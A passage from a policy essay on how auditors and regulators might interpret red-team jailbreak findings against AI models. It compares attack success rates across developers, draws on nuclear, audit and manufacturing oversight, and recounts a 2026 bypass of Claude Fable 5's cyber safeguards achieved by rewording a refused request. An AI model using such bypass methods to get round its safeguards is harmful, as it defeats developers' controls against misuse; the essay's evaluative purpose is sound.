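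Both measures could be right, because they cover different work. Risk assessment is the study of how dangerous a model might be. A C+ in it means "uneven validity or elicitation" and "little external input". Two companies could study the dangers equally well and then build very different safeguards. FAR.AI tested only safeguards against misuse, so a company gets no credit on the leaderboard for its other safety work.

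The grade may also be too coarse to separate the three companies. "Little external input" fits OpenAI poorly, since it had AISI and four private organisations attack GPT-5.6 before release. The panel was presumably grading the company's overall practice rather than a single launch. Still, anyone who used the C+ to predict how well the three companies' models would resist known attacks would have been badly wrong about at least one.

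Anthropic and OpenAI both scored zero on FAR.AI's test, so the results can't show which of them did better work, or whether either did much more than prepare for known attacks. FAR.AI also tests models before release for many developers. If any of these four were its clients, they may have been better prepared for its methods than for other testers'.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with clean jailbreak results, are also the only two with a concrete way for outsiders to report jailbreaks. This difference matches the results better than the FLI grades do. Reports give a company more examples to learn from, which could strengthen its safeguards. Strong safeguards could also be why a company invites reports, since it has less to fear from them.

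### Budgets, products and false refusals

Differences in budget may explain part of the gap between developers. A small company couldn't match the 700,000 hours of chip time OpenAI used to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, or its plan to continue automated red-teaming after release. But Google is one of the world's richest companies, and FAR.AI's entire random search on Gemini cost about $5,000 in model fees. A lack of money is therefore unlikely to explain a developer's failure to look for weaknesses this common, though it might explain a failure to build a strong defence.

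Safety budgets are also partly a result of the safety process, because managers decide how much to spend on safeguards. A low safety budget at a rich company is therefore a sign of weak safety work and doesn't excuse it.

Product choices justify easy red-team findings better in some domains than in others. OpenAI wants to give people broad access to GPT-5.6's cyber abilities because its tests suggest that the model is better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. Its safeguards therefore focus on making large-scale malicious use harder while allowing everyday security work. A developer with this aim may tolerate some cyber jailbreaks that a more restrictive one would try to prevent. AISI suggests that a domain with few harmless uses is easier to protect without getting in the way of legitimate users. That may be one reason so many companies have protected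 biology best.

FAR.AI's test didn't include harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have tied for first. Anthropic's service blocked all the plain requests, which could mean that its filters are accurate or that they block almost anything on a dangerous subject. The deliberate safety margin in Fable 5's cyber classifiers makes some overblocking likely. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.989 on OpenAI's own test for not refusing harmless biology questions, which is some evidence that a developer can get a clean result without many false refusals, but that test covered only one of the five domains.

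### One setting, 45 points

Results can also depend on a setting that has little to do with how carefully the developer tested its safeguards. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared 15 closed models for Cisco. They tested each model with 2,006 single prompts and ran a total of 6,986 conversations in which the attacker could respond to the model's refusals.

One clear comparison is between two configurations of Grok 4.1 Fast, one with reasoning on and one with it off. In conversations, the attack success rate was 88.30% with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on. With single prompts, it was 34.15% with reasoning off and 23.98% with it on. The same company offered both configurations, so testers could form very different opinions of its safety work depending on which one they tested.

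FAR.AI reduced this problem by running Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning level, where it expected them to be hardest to break. It first screened Fable 5 and Sol at a medium level and still found nothing worth retesting at a higher one. The settings therefore favoured the two models that did badly, so they can't explain the gap. Grok and Gemini might have even weaker safeguards at lower reasoning levels.

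A developer is still responsible for the settings it offers. If SpaceXAI had measured both configurations before release, it would have known that one was far easier to attack, and could have added other protections or warned its customers. For this reason, Conley and Chang want developers to publish how such settings affect safety.

The style of attack also changes the ranking of models. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with single prompts and 24.68% in conversations, and the rate for Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.10% to 73.35%. The rate for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell from about 34% to 7.89%, the lowest of any model in conversations. Eight of the 15 models had a gap of more than 15 percentage points between the two tests.

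Conley and Chang's results also make it possible to compare the variation within companies with the variation between them:

| Developer | Models or configurations | Attack success rate in conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 11.16% to 16.20% |
| OpenAI | 4 | 12.18% to 24.68% |
| Amazon | 3 | 7.89% to 30.85% |
| SpaceXAI | 2 | 43.47% to 88.30% |
| Google | 1 | 73.35% |

In Cisco's results, two OpenAI models from the same generation, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, differed by a factor of two, and Amazon's models differed by a factor of nearly four. A finding about one model is therefore weak evidence about everything a company does. But the ranges for Google and SpaceXAI lie entirely above those of the other three companies. Google and SpaceXAI are also the two developers whose models broke in FAR.AI's test, although Cisco used older models and different attacks. This agreement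 makes it less likely that FAR.AI's result came from a peculiarity of its toolkit.

The tests measured somewhat different things, so their agreement supports only limited conclusions. Cisco's prompts included subjects such as profanity and hate speech, on which companies may reasonably have different policies. Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product might add. They also chose many of their prompts for their difficulty, so the percentages don't indicate how often ordinary users would get harmful answers.

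### Too few developers for a correlation

These comparisons cover too few developers to establish a correlation between easy findings and the quality of a company's safety process. Only four companies have both an FLI grade and a FAR.AI test result. Even if grades and results were unrelated, the company with the lowest grade would have the worst test result one time in four.

The match between clean results and routes for reporting jailbreaks is only slightly stronger evidence. A random choice of two of the four companies would pick Anthropic and OpenAI one time in six. The evidence is even weaker than those odds suggest, because anyone who examines enough company practices after seeing the results will eventually find one that fits.

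Even a perfect match on a finer scale could still be chance. Four companies can be ranked in 24 different orders, so two unrelated rankings would match about 4% of the time. Testing more models from the same companies helps less than it seems to, because a company's models share its managers, budgets and tools. The seven models FAR.AI tested and the 15 Cisco tested are therefore not separate observations of how companies work.

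The practices that might matter also tend to occur together. Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced layered defences in 2025, accept reports of jailbreaks, and had more than a year to improve their safeguards before FAR.AI's test. Four companies are too few to separate the effects of these practices or to rule out an unmeasured difference.

AISI could test the link more directly, because it has timed attacks on many systems and knows something about the safety work behind those systems. It would need to score each company's safety process before AISI's red team began, since people who already know that an attack on a model succeeded in 10 minutes are likely to think less of the work that went into it.

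## How other regulators read defect counts

Four AI companies are too few to show whether companies with easily found weaknesses also do poor safety work. Regulators in older industries have many more cases and have written rules about what to conclude from a defect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades failings at nuclear plants, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to judge drug manufacturing from a few reported figures. Under ISO 2859, an international standard for buyers and suppliers, inspection becomes stricter or looser according to recent results.

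### Nuclear plants: colours and columns

The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process, in use since 2000, relies on inspection findings and on performance indicators that operators report every quarter. At least two inspectors work permanently at each plant.

According to the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), when a pump breaks, the finding is the poor work that caused the breakdown, such as a failure to write an adequate maintenance procedure, and not the breakdown itself. Inspectors therefore have to trace a defect back to something the operator did badly before they can record a finding.

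The NRC then gives the finding a colour according to how much it raised the yearly frequency of core damage, meaning serious damage to the reactor's fuel:

| Colour | Increase in the yearly frequency of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in a million |
| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

The colour also depends on how long the fault lasted. Suppose a faulty pump adds 4 in 100,000 to the yearly frequency of core damage while it is out of action. If it is out for an eighth of a year, the average increase over the year is 5 in a million, so the finding is White. If it is out all year, the finding is Yellow. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks is also meant to have levels that rise in multiples, but its graders add up judgments rather than calculating a probability.

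The worst results determine a plant's place in a table called the Action Matrix, which sets the NRC's response:

| Column | Results | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green only | Routine inspection |
| 2 | White | An extra inspection |
| 3 | One Yellow | A larger inspection, which considers whether the plant's safety culture contributed |
| 4 | Several Yellows or one Red | A still larger inspection, with the NRC's own assessment of safety culture |

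A fifth column is for plants with unacceptable performance, which the NRC can order to shut down. For 2025, 90 of the 95 operating reactors were in Column 1 and the other five were in Column 2, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. Serious findings are now so rare that they hardly distinguish one plant from another.

### Problems that operators find themselves

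Until 2026, a White finding moved a plant to Column 2 even if the operator had discovered the problem. Gavrilas (2025) proposed in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* to stop counting such findings in the matrix, so that operators would have more reason to look for faults. Inspectors would still check the repairs. Gavrilas, then the NRC's executive director for operations, estimated that operators had found about 20% of the White problems from 2015 to 2024. The figure is rough because old inspection reports don't always make clear who found the problem.

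Gavrilas also listed the objections. Operators must already find and record their own problems, so they may not need a reward. Leaving these findings out of the matrix could hide a plant's decline, and the follow-up inspection would be less thorough. Operators and inspectors might argue over who found what. The commissioners approved the change in January 2026 (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*).

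Giving operators credit for problems they find themselves makes sense when deciding how much extra inspection a plant needs, since the operator's own checks have worked. It is less useful for judging how the problems arose. The hypothetical Developer A, which caught 190 of its 200 weaknesses, would get credit for all 190 even though it built its system carelessly.

The commissioners also decided to stop adding up White findings. Previously, three in one performance area moved a plant to Column 3. Gavrilas pointed out that no plant had reached Column 3 this way since 2015, but the NRC had made that harder the same year by raising the threshold from two to three. McKenna (2023), in *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review*, reported that the higher threshold had left a gap, because plants with two White findings no longer got an independent look at their safety culture. Some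 NRC staff disagreed and thought the higher threshold was right for safety culture reviews too. The NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) put the new rules into its inspection manual in May.

### Many small findings with one cause

Inspectors can label a finding with an underlying cause as well as a colour. The labels cover three "cross-cutting" areas: human performance, how well the plant identifies and resolves problems, and whether employees feel free to raise safety concerns. The present system dates from after 2002, when damage found in the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio led the commissioners to ask for closer attention to safety culture.

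Under the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), a plant has a cross-cutting theme if it gets at least 20 findings in human performance, or 12 in problem identification and resolution, over four quarters. For employees' freedom to raise concerns, one finding in 18 months is enough. If a theme appears in three assessment letters in a row, the NRC opens a cross-cutting issue and follows up on it. Almost all the findings behind a theme may be Green, and Green findings don't move a plant out of Column 1.

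These small findings have some predictive value. Gavrilas cites an NRC review which found that plants with a theme were at least twice as likely as others to leave Column 1. They were also nearly twice as likely to have a precursor event, one that could have led towards core damage, within the next year. McKenna's team used data from 2007 to 2021, or roughly 1,500 reactor-years for about 100 reactors. The NRC division in charge of reactor oversight agreed that accumulating these labels is a meaningful sign of possible decline, whichever column a plant is in.

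Part of the link may arise because inspectors who look harder at one plant than another will probably find more problems there, both small and large. Precursor events are better evidence because many of them start with something nobody could overlook, such as a loss of outside power.

The effect is also modest. If an ordinary plant has a 5% chance of leaving Column 1 in a year, a plant with a theme has about a 10% chance. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2, compared with 16 for the good test in the hypothetical example of easy AI findings. A real system with trained inspectors and 15 years of data produced much weaker evidence than that example assumed, although predicting a decline is harder than judging a plant's present condition.

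The NRC has had to choose between false alarms and missed warnings. In 2015 it began requiring six findings with the same detailed cause, rather than four, to identify one kind of theme. The old rule would have produced 89 themes since then, half of them lasting only one assessment period. The new rules produced 18, and the NRC opened only two cross-cutting issues. Some inspectors told the staff that the thresholds were too high for the program to be effective.

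### When the inspectors change

The number of Green findings has depended heavily on how inspectors apply the rules. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) separates problems that inspectors identified from those that became obvious when they affected equipment or operations. Findings by inspectors fell sharply between 2015 and 2020 and then rose, while the others changed much less. The pandemic interrupted inspections in 2020. The NRC's regional offices had also recorded different numbers of Green findings, with the largest differences in 2013, and in 2015 the agency trained inspectors to apply the threshold more consistently.

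King, Gavrilas's successor, therefore gave more weight to measures that leave less room for judgment. Precursor events have fallen by about 60% over 25 years, and reactors have had about half as many emergency shutdowns a year since 2020 as in the program's first five years. The average number of findings above Green has been about 70% lower since 2015 than in 2000–2014. Some of that drop came from changes to the security criteria, and much of it came from plant modifications that made any one equipment failure less dangerous, so the same poor maintenance may now get a less serious colour rating than in 2000.

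In March 2026 the commissioners approved fewer inspections and a higher threshold for recording a finding, according to *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026). King's staff had proposed cutting routine inspection hours by 38%, and the commissioners accepted the plan with some changes. Under the new threshold, inspectors can generally record a problem only if it has had some actual impact. Both changes will reduce the number of Green findings even if the plants stay the same.

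The May 2026 manual still requires 20 or 12 findings for a theme, so fewer plants are likely to have one. King had listed this effect on cross-cutting issues as a possible drawback, and the commissioners had already told the staff to reconsider the thresholds. Until the staff do so, the NRC risks losing some of the small findings that its research linked to later decline.

### Audit firms: defects in public, causes in private

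The NRC includes the cause in its definition of a finding, whereas the PCAOB keeps defects and causes in separate parts of its reports. PCAOB inspectors choose some of a firm's completed audits and check the work. Part I.A lists audits in which the firm didn't have enough evidence for the opinion it gave. Part I.B lists other breaches of the rules, and Part I.C lists possible breaches of the auditor's independence. Part II contains criticisms of the firm's quality control system, which is the closest equivalent to an AI developer's upstream process.

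The PCAOB's *Inspection Procedures* warns readers not to infer a quality control finding from any deficiency, or combination of deficiencies, in Part I. The warning has a legal background. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that created the PCAOB, the quality control criticisms in Part II stay confidential if the firm remedies them to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months; otherwise, the Board can publish them. Readers who could deduce Part II from Part I would learn what the law keeps secret, so the warning isn't evidence that bad audits and bad quality control are unrelated.

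Confidentiality gives firms a strong reason to fix their quality control within the year, but it also keeps investors from distinguishing a firm that had no criticisms from one that had serious criticisms and dealt with them. When the Board does publish part of Part II, investors learn, at least a year late, that something was wrong and that the firm failed to fix it in time.

### Why a 60% deficiency rate is not a failure rate

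The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) explains that the Board inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year, and most smaller firms at least once every three years. The Board chooses some audits at random and others because they seem risky, based on factors such as the client's industry or size, and the firm can't influence the choice.

At the accounting firm BDO, 18 of the 30 audits that inspectors reviewed in 2024 appeared in Part I.A, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. That 60% deficiency rate doesn't necessarily apply to all of BDO's audits.

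Suppose a firm audits 300 companies. Sixty are risky clients, and 50% of their audits are deficient. The other 240 are ordinary clients, and 5% of their audits are deficient, so the overall rate is 14%. If inspectors review 24 risky audits and six ordinary ones, they will find that about 41% are deficient. If they review 15 of each the next year, the rate they find will fall to about 28%, even though the firm's work hasn't changed.

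An outsider who knew how the inspectors chose each audit could correct for this by giving the ordinary audits more weight. But the sample has only six ordinary audits, so the correction would be very imprecise. Even a random sample of 30 audits with a 60% deficiency rate would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* makes the same point, that results may not be comparable between firms or from year to year. It adds that a deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong. The Center represents audit firms, so it has an interest in playing down bad results, but its argument about sampling is sound. A deficient audit of accurate accounts is much like a jailbreak that yields nothing dangerous, because in both cases a control failed but perhaps nobody was harmed.

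A good inspection report also proves little. The PCAOB's *2026 Inspections Procedures* states that a report gives no assurance that the rest of a firm's work is free of deficiencies.

There is little clear evidence that deficiency rates track audit quality in general. One possible check is how often companies have to correct their published accounts. NACD, an association of American company directors, discusses a report in which "Big R" restatements, the most serious corrections, fell to 18% of all restatements over seven years before the pandemic. NACD notes that inspection results and restatements could lead to opposite conclusions about whether audits were improving. Restatements are an imperfect check, though, because a company restates its accounts only after somebody notices the error.

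In 2026, the PCAOB's mostly new board announced plans to focus on each firm's overall quality control system instead of deficiencies in specific audits. Accounting Today quotes the chair, Demetrios Logothetis, as saying this includes "the governance, culture, risk assessment, monitoring, and remediation". The plan would give the board more direct evidence about process than counting bad audits does. The board would still need to check some audits, because a firm's staff can ignore an excellent quality manual.

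### Drug factories: figures that did not separate good from bad

The FDA wanted to detect weak manufacturing before it led to drug shortages. The FDA's *Quality Metrics for Drug Manufacturing* recounts how the agency asked for ideas in 2013 and proposed a mandatory reporting program in July 2015. Manufacturers would have submitted four figures for each product:

- the lot acceptance rate, or the share of batches that pass
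- the number of quality complaints, divided by the number of doses distributed
- how often the laboratory dismissed a failed test as a testing error
- how often the company finished its annual product reviews on time

Three more figures were optional, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists: the involvement of senior managers, the effectiveness of corrective action, and process capability. The optional figures measured process more directly than the required ones but are harder to define in a way every company would follow.

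Drug companies objected at once. RAPS reported that they wanted to know how the FDA would use the figures, and that the trade association PhRMA questioned whether the agency had the legal authority to demand them. In November 2016 the FDA dropped the figure for annual reviews and proposed a voluntary phase. AgencyIQ's *The FDA takes a new look at Quality Metrics* reports that the agency promised not to punish errors in data that companies submitted in good faith. Industry groups replied that the remaining three figures would still reveal little about manufacturing quality.

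Some evidence supported the complaint. ISPE's *Quality Metrics Pilot Program* describes the pharmaceutical engineering society's trial, which eventually covered 83 sites at 28 companies. After the first 44 sites, the society stopped collecting the figure for on-time annual reviews because it didn't distinguish one site from another.

Manufacturers who later took part in the FDA's own trial programs told the agency that lot acceptance rates and dismissed test results didn't adequately separate good sites from poor ones, according to Citeline's *Program Participants Urge The FDA To Adopt Some Pharmaceutical Quality Metrics*. They recommended measuring how often a site gets a product right the first time, its process capability, and whether it keeps to its production schedule. These measures would probably reveal more about their factories, which makes the criticism more believable, even though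 companies have an interest in avoiding embarrassing figures.

Slides from the FDA show how a simple acceptance rate can make the factory with the worse final result look better. In one example, the only batch ready for sale passed, but two of nine earlier batches, from production steps or packaging, failed, giving an overall acceptance rate of 80%. In another, one of two batches ready for sale failed after all 13 of the other batches had passed, giving an overall rate of 93%.

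A low acceptance rate can also come from strict inspectors rather than careless production. If the FDA used the rate to decide which factories to visit, managers would have a reason to accept doubtful batches. Measuring how often a site gets a product right the first time avoids part of this problem, because batches that passed only after extra work also count against the site.

Companies also recorded the data in different ways. RAPS quotes the complaint that there was no standard way of reporting and that the FDA hadn't helped to define one. According to RAPS, when the agency later sought comments on a pared-down program, it was still asking whether to collect figures by site or by product and how to define a "product family". It was also considering measures of quality culture and how reliably manufacturers deliver their products.

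### ISO 2859: tightening after failures

Under Dodge and Romig's sampling plans, inspectors judge one batch at a time. ISO 2859, which *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026) traces to the American military standard MIL-STD 105, also takes account of the supplier's recent record. The buyer specifies an acceptance quality limit, roughly the worst tolerable average defect level over a long series of batches.

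Inspection starts at the normal level. According to the chart in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, inspectors change the level as follows:

- from normal to tightened, if they reject two out of five or fewer consecutive lots
- from tightened to normal, after they accept five lots in a row
- from normal to reduced, once a "switching score" reaches 30
- from reduced to normal, after one rejection

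If inspectors reject five lots under tightened inspection, they stop inspecting until the supplier improves. *Acceptance Sampling*, a guide from the testing-machine maker Instron, explains the score used to decide when to switch to reduced inspection. In a single-sample plan that allows at most one defective item, each accepted lot adds 2 points and a rejection resets the score to zero. The switch also requires steady production and the approval of whoever is in charge of the inspection.

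Here is how the rules would work over 40 lots:

| Lots | Level | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Normal | Accepted | The score rises to 12 |
| 7 | Normal | Rejected | The score returns to 0 |
| 8–9 | Normal | Accepted | The score rises to 4 |
| 10 | Normal | Rejected | Two rejections in four lots, so inspection tightens |
| 11 | Tightened | Accepted | The supplier needs four more in a row |
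| 12 | Tightened | Rejected | The run starts again |
| 13–17 | Tightened | Accepted | Five in a row, so inspection returns to normal with a score of 0 |
| 18–32 | Normal | Accepted | The score reaches 30, so inspection can be reduced |
| 33–39 | Reduced | Accepted | No change |
| 40 | Reduced | Rejected | Inspection returns to normal |

The supplier needed 15 good lots in a row to earn reduced inspection and lost it with one bad lot. The length of the run makes it informative. Suppose a good supplier's lots pass 98% of the time and a poor supplier's 80% of the time. The good supplier is only about 1.2 times as likely as the poor one to have a single lot accepted, but about 21 times as likely to have 15 accepted in a row (74% versus 3.5%). Two or more rejections in five lots would happen 0.4% of the time with the good supplier and 26% with the poor one.

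The evidence that these rules track the process is therefore mathematical and depends on random samples and independent results. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) limits the method to a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process. Inspectors have to apply the rules separately to each process. The rules can also show that quality has fallen without showing the cause.

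The 2026 edition lets inspectors skip some lots if quality stays high, but only after both the producer and the product qualify. Even in a system this mechanical, a good run of test results isn't enough by itself for the buyer to stop testing every lot.

### Conditions that AI lacks

In the nuclear, audit and ISO systems, a defect mostly determines how closely inspectors look next. A White finding at a nuclear plant leads to an extra inspection, and two rejected lots under the ISO system lead to tighter sampling. None of the three treats one ordinary defect as proof of a bad organisation, though a Red finding at a nuclear plant comes close. In all three, the inspectors choose what to examine, not the organisation under inspection. The FDA's program, which ran into the most trouble, would have relied on figures that companies calculated themselves.

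These systems depend on specifications that stay fixed long enough to compare results. Nuclear operators have licence conditions, auditors have professional standards, and buyers using ISO 2859 set a quality limit in advance. When the NRC changes a threshold, analysts know the date and can adjust for the change. AI developers write their own policies on what a model should refuse, and they still have no common specification limit.

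The regulators also have many comparable units, such as the roughly 1,500 reactor-years that the safety culture review drew on. A developer with four major releases a year would need almost four years to collect the 15 clean results that ISO 2859 requires for reduced inspection, and its process would probably change in that time.

The NRC and the PCAOB have legal access to the records behind a defect. NRC inspectors can ask to see the maintenance procedure for a broken pump, and PCAOB inspectors can read the working papers for the audits they select. Even the FDA, which inspects drug factories, faced a legal challenge when it asked for four numbers. Outside testers of AI models mostly see what the developer agrees to show them, so they can seldom trace a jailbreak to the work that should have prevented it.

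## How AI auditors and regulators could use the findings

Nuclear and audit regulators usually respond to an ordinary defect by inspecting more closely. In June 2026, the US government responded to one reported bypass of an AI model's safeguards by imposing export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline worldwide. Officials knew about the bypass but had little public evidence about the work behind the safeguards, and few legal ways to get more.

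### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Only selected organisations could use Mythos 5, for defensive security work. Within about two days, Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the bypass to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June.

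The next day, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The bypass had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that day, called them minor and previously known. The company's fuller account on 30 June added that the model had also written code showing how to exploit one of them.

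Officials were worried about the power of the underlying model. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an administration official said other models weren't national security threats because they hadn't passed the bar that Mythos set. Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic's side also complained that it was given a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat.

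The government probably had reasons for the controls besides the bypass. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear how the White House had learned of this. The severity of the government's response is therefore a poor guide to how serious the finding was.

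On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

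### What one finding showed

On the published evidence, the bypass added little danger. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding that weaker models could do the same, but outside experts reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and concluded that the model had done ordinary defensive work. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed a letter saying that several other models could review code similarly.

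The government's best reply is that the first example may not show everything a bypass allows. Fable 5's safeguards restricted access to a model that Anthropic described as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people. That was a good reason to try the technique on more dangerous requests straight away. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it doesn't say in its account how many such requests anyone tried.

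Whether the safeguards failed depends on what Anthropic meant them to block. Anthropic called the behaviour a borderline case that Fable 5 blocked only out of caution. If so, the control grade would be 0. But Anthropic's description of its classifiers lists finding vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests they should block, and Kahn reports that Fable 5 had refused a more direct request for the same help. If Anthropic meant to block such requests, the grade would probably be 3, since rewording a refused request is hardly a new method. An auditor could settle the question with a copy of the blocking policy from before 9 June.

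The finding revealed least about Anthropic's process. The company says that the American government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff had red-teamed the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. It hasn't said publicly whether any of them tried this kind of request. They may have tried it and judged the answers harmless. If none of them tried it, the test plan had a surprising gap, and the government shared responsibility for it as one of the testers.

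An administration official told Axios that Anthropic "knew a jailbreak could happen" and released the model anyway. That is true in a general sense, since Anthropic had said at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible, but it doesn't mean Anthropic knew about this weakness. Anthropic's handling of Amazon's report would be better evidence about its process, though the two sides disagree about what happened.

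Moussouris argued that nobody could fix the weakness without making the model less useful to defenders. She was partly right. Anthropic blocked the technique, but the block caused more false alarms for people doing routine programming.

Developers also can't tell which findings would bring the controls back. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the June letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries but applied to all foreign nationals, and didn't explain which of those uses the models enabled. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) found that the letter ending the controls gave no criteria for reimposing them and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic objected that treating a narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would halt new releases by every frontier developer. That is hard to dispute, since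 AISI has broken every system it has tested.

### What the law lets officials see

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, test their safeguards with outside help and decide whether to release a model, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and of how much outsiders were involved. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about these matters, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.

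Summaries provide limited help in tracing a jailbreak. A developer can comply with SB 53 without publishing its test logs, and the law's reporting rules don't require it to send them to the state. If it redacts a published document, it must keep the full version for five years.

The law's incident reports won't help much either. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition requires actual harm, except when a model deceives its own developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Developers therefore don't have to report a jailbreak that only testers have used, however easy or dangerous it is. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's annual summary, which starts in 2027, will be anonymized.

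SB 53 is relevant to Anthropic's defence of Fable 5. The law doesn't count a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information that people can already get in much the same form elsewhere, unless the other source is a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model behind chatbots. A developer can't use this exclusion just because a rival's AI gives the same answers. Anthropic's severity scale leaves that loophole open for jailbreaks that work on every leading model.

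From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Incident reports are useful after an attack but don't reveal what a developer tested before release. Illinois's SB 315 could reveal more, because it requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require such audits (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

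The European Union's AI Act imposes the most direct duty to test. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing. Articles 91 and 92 let the European Commission request documents and run its own model evaluations. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can comply, including by using independent evaluators. The Act's duty to report serious incidents again depends on harm, so officials would have to ask for records of a jailbreak that caused no harm.

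US federal officials rely mainly on cooperation. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that President Trump rescinded an earlier scheme under which the Commerce Department would have collected red-team results. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary oversight instead. After the suspension, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, report significant jailbreaks and share its fixes for testing. These promises could provide much of what an auditor needs, but they cover only one company, and Spencer Fane says the specific terms behind the Commerce letter remain undisclosed.

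### A procedure for reading findings

Auditors and regulators could learn more from red-team findings by following the same steps each time. Most of the steps below come from earlier work, but the combination is new and untested.

1. Give every model the same amount of testing, as FAR.AI does with its prepared attacks. The testers would run a fixed number of prepared attacks, then spend a fixed number of expert hours adapting to the model's answers. They would keep part of the attack set secret, much as machine learning researchers hold back data for a final test, and would report failed attempts as well as successful ones.

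2. Grade danger and control failure separately, using the facts at the release date. The capability gain and breadth scores from Anthropic's draft severity scale can measure danger, and the control grade covers the safeguards.

3. Ask whether the developer knew about the weakness and why it escaped, using its logs from before the release. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that audits which test a model alone, or treat the finished application as a black box, miss how its parts interact. With Fable 5, an auditor would examine the model's trained refusals, the classifiers and the switch to Opus 4.8 together.

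4. Time the repair and check that it lasts. Majumdar and colleagues recommend checking that a repair hasn't caused new trouble. Testers should also rerun the attack and close variations of it, both after the repair and on the next release. DeepSeek's unrepaired jailbreak would have failed this check.

5. Compare each release with the one before, running both old and new attacks on both models. This borrows Shewhart's idea of plotting results over time.

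6. Let poor results trigger a deeper audit before any penalty. This follows the example of ISO 2859 and the NRC.

The thresholds for the last step might look like this:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| No grade 3 control failures | Routine testing of the next release |
| One grade 3 control failure | An auditor reads the records for that finding |
| Several unrelated ones, or one that returns after repair | A full audit of the threat model, test logs and release decisions |
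| An audit finds false statements, or a refusal to repair a serious weakness | A penalty |

Auditing before penalizing protects careful developers from being punished for bad luck. In the earlier illustration with 1,000 developers, automatic penalties would fall on 240 developers with weak processes and 35 with strong ones. Checking the records first would take 275 reviews but could clear most of the 35. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so the real number of reviews would be small.

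A regulator may still have to act before an audit is complete. If a jailbreak gives large numbers of people expert help with a biological weapon, the developer should restrict the model at once, and the regulator should have the power to require this. The restriction is an emergency measure rather than a judgment of the company's safety process, so it should end when testers confirm that the jailbreak has been fixed.

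Under this procedure, Amazon's report would have led officials to test how far the bypass reached and to read Anthropic's logs. The published evidence of danger would not have justified a worldwide suspension. If officials had separate evidence that a hostile government was using Mythos, they could have acted on that evidence and disclosed that they were doing so, at least to Anthropic.

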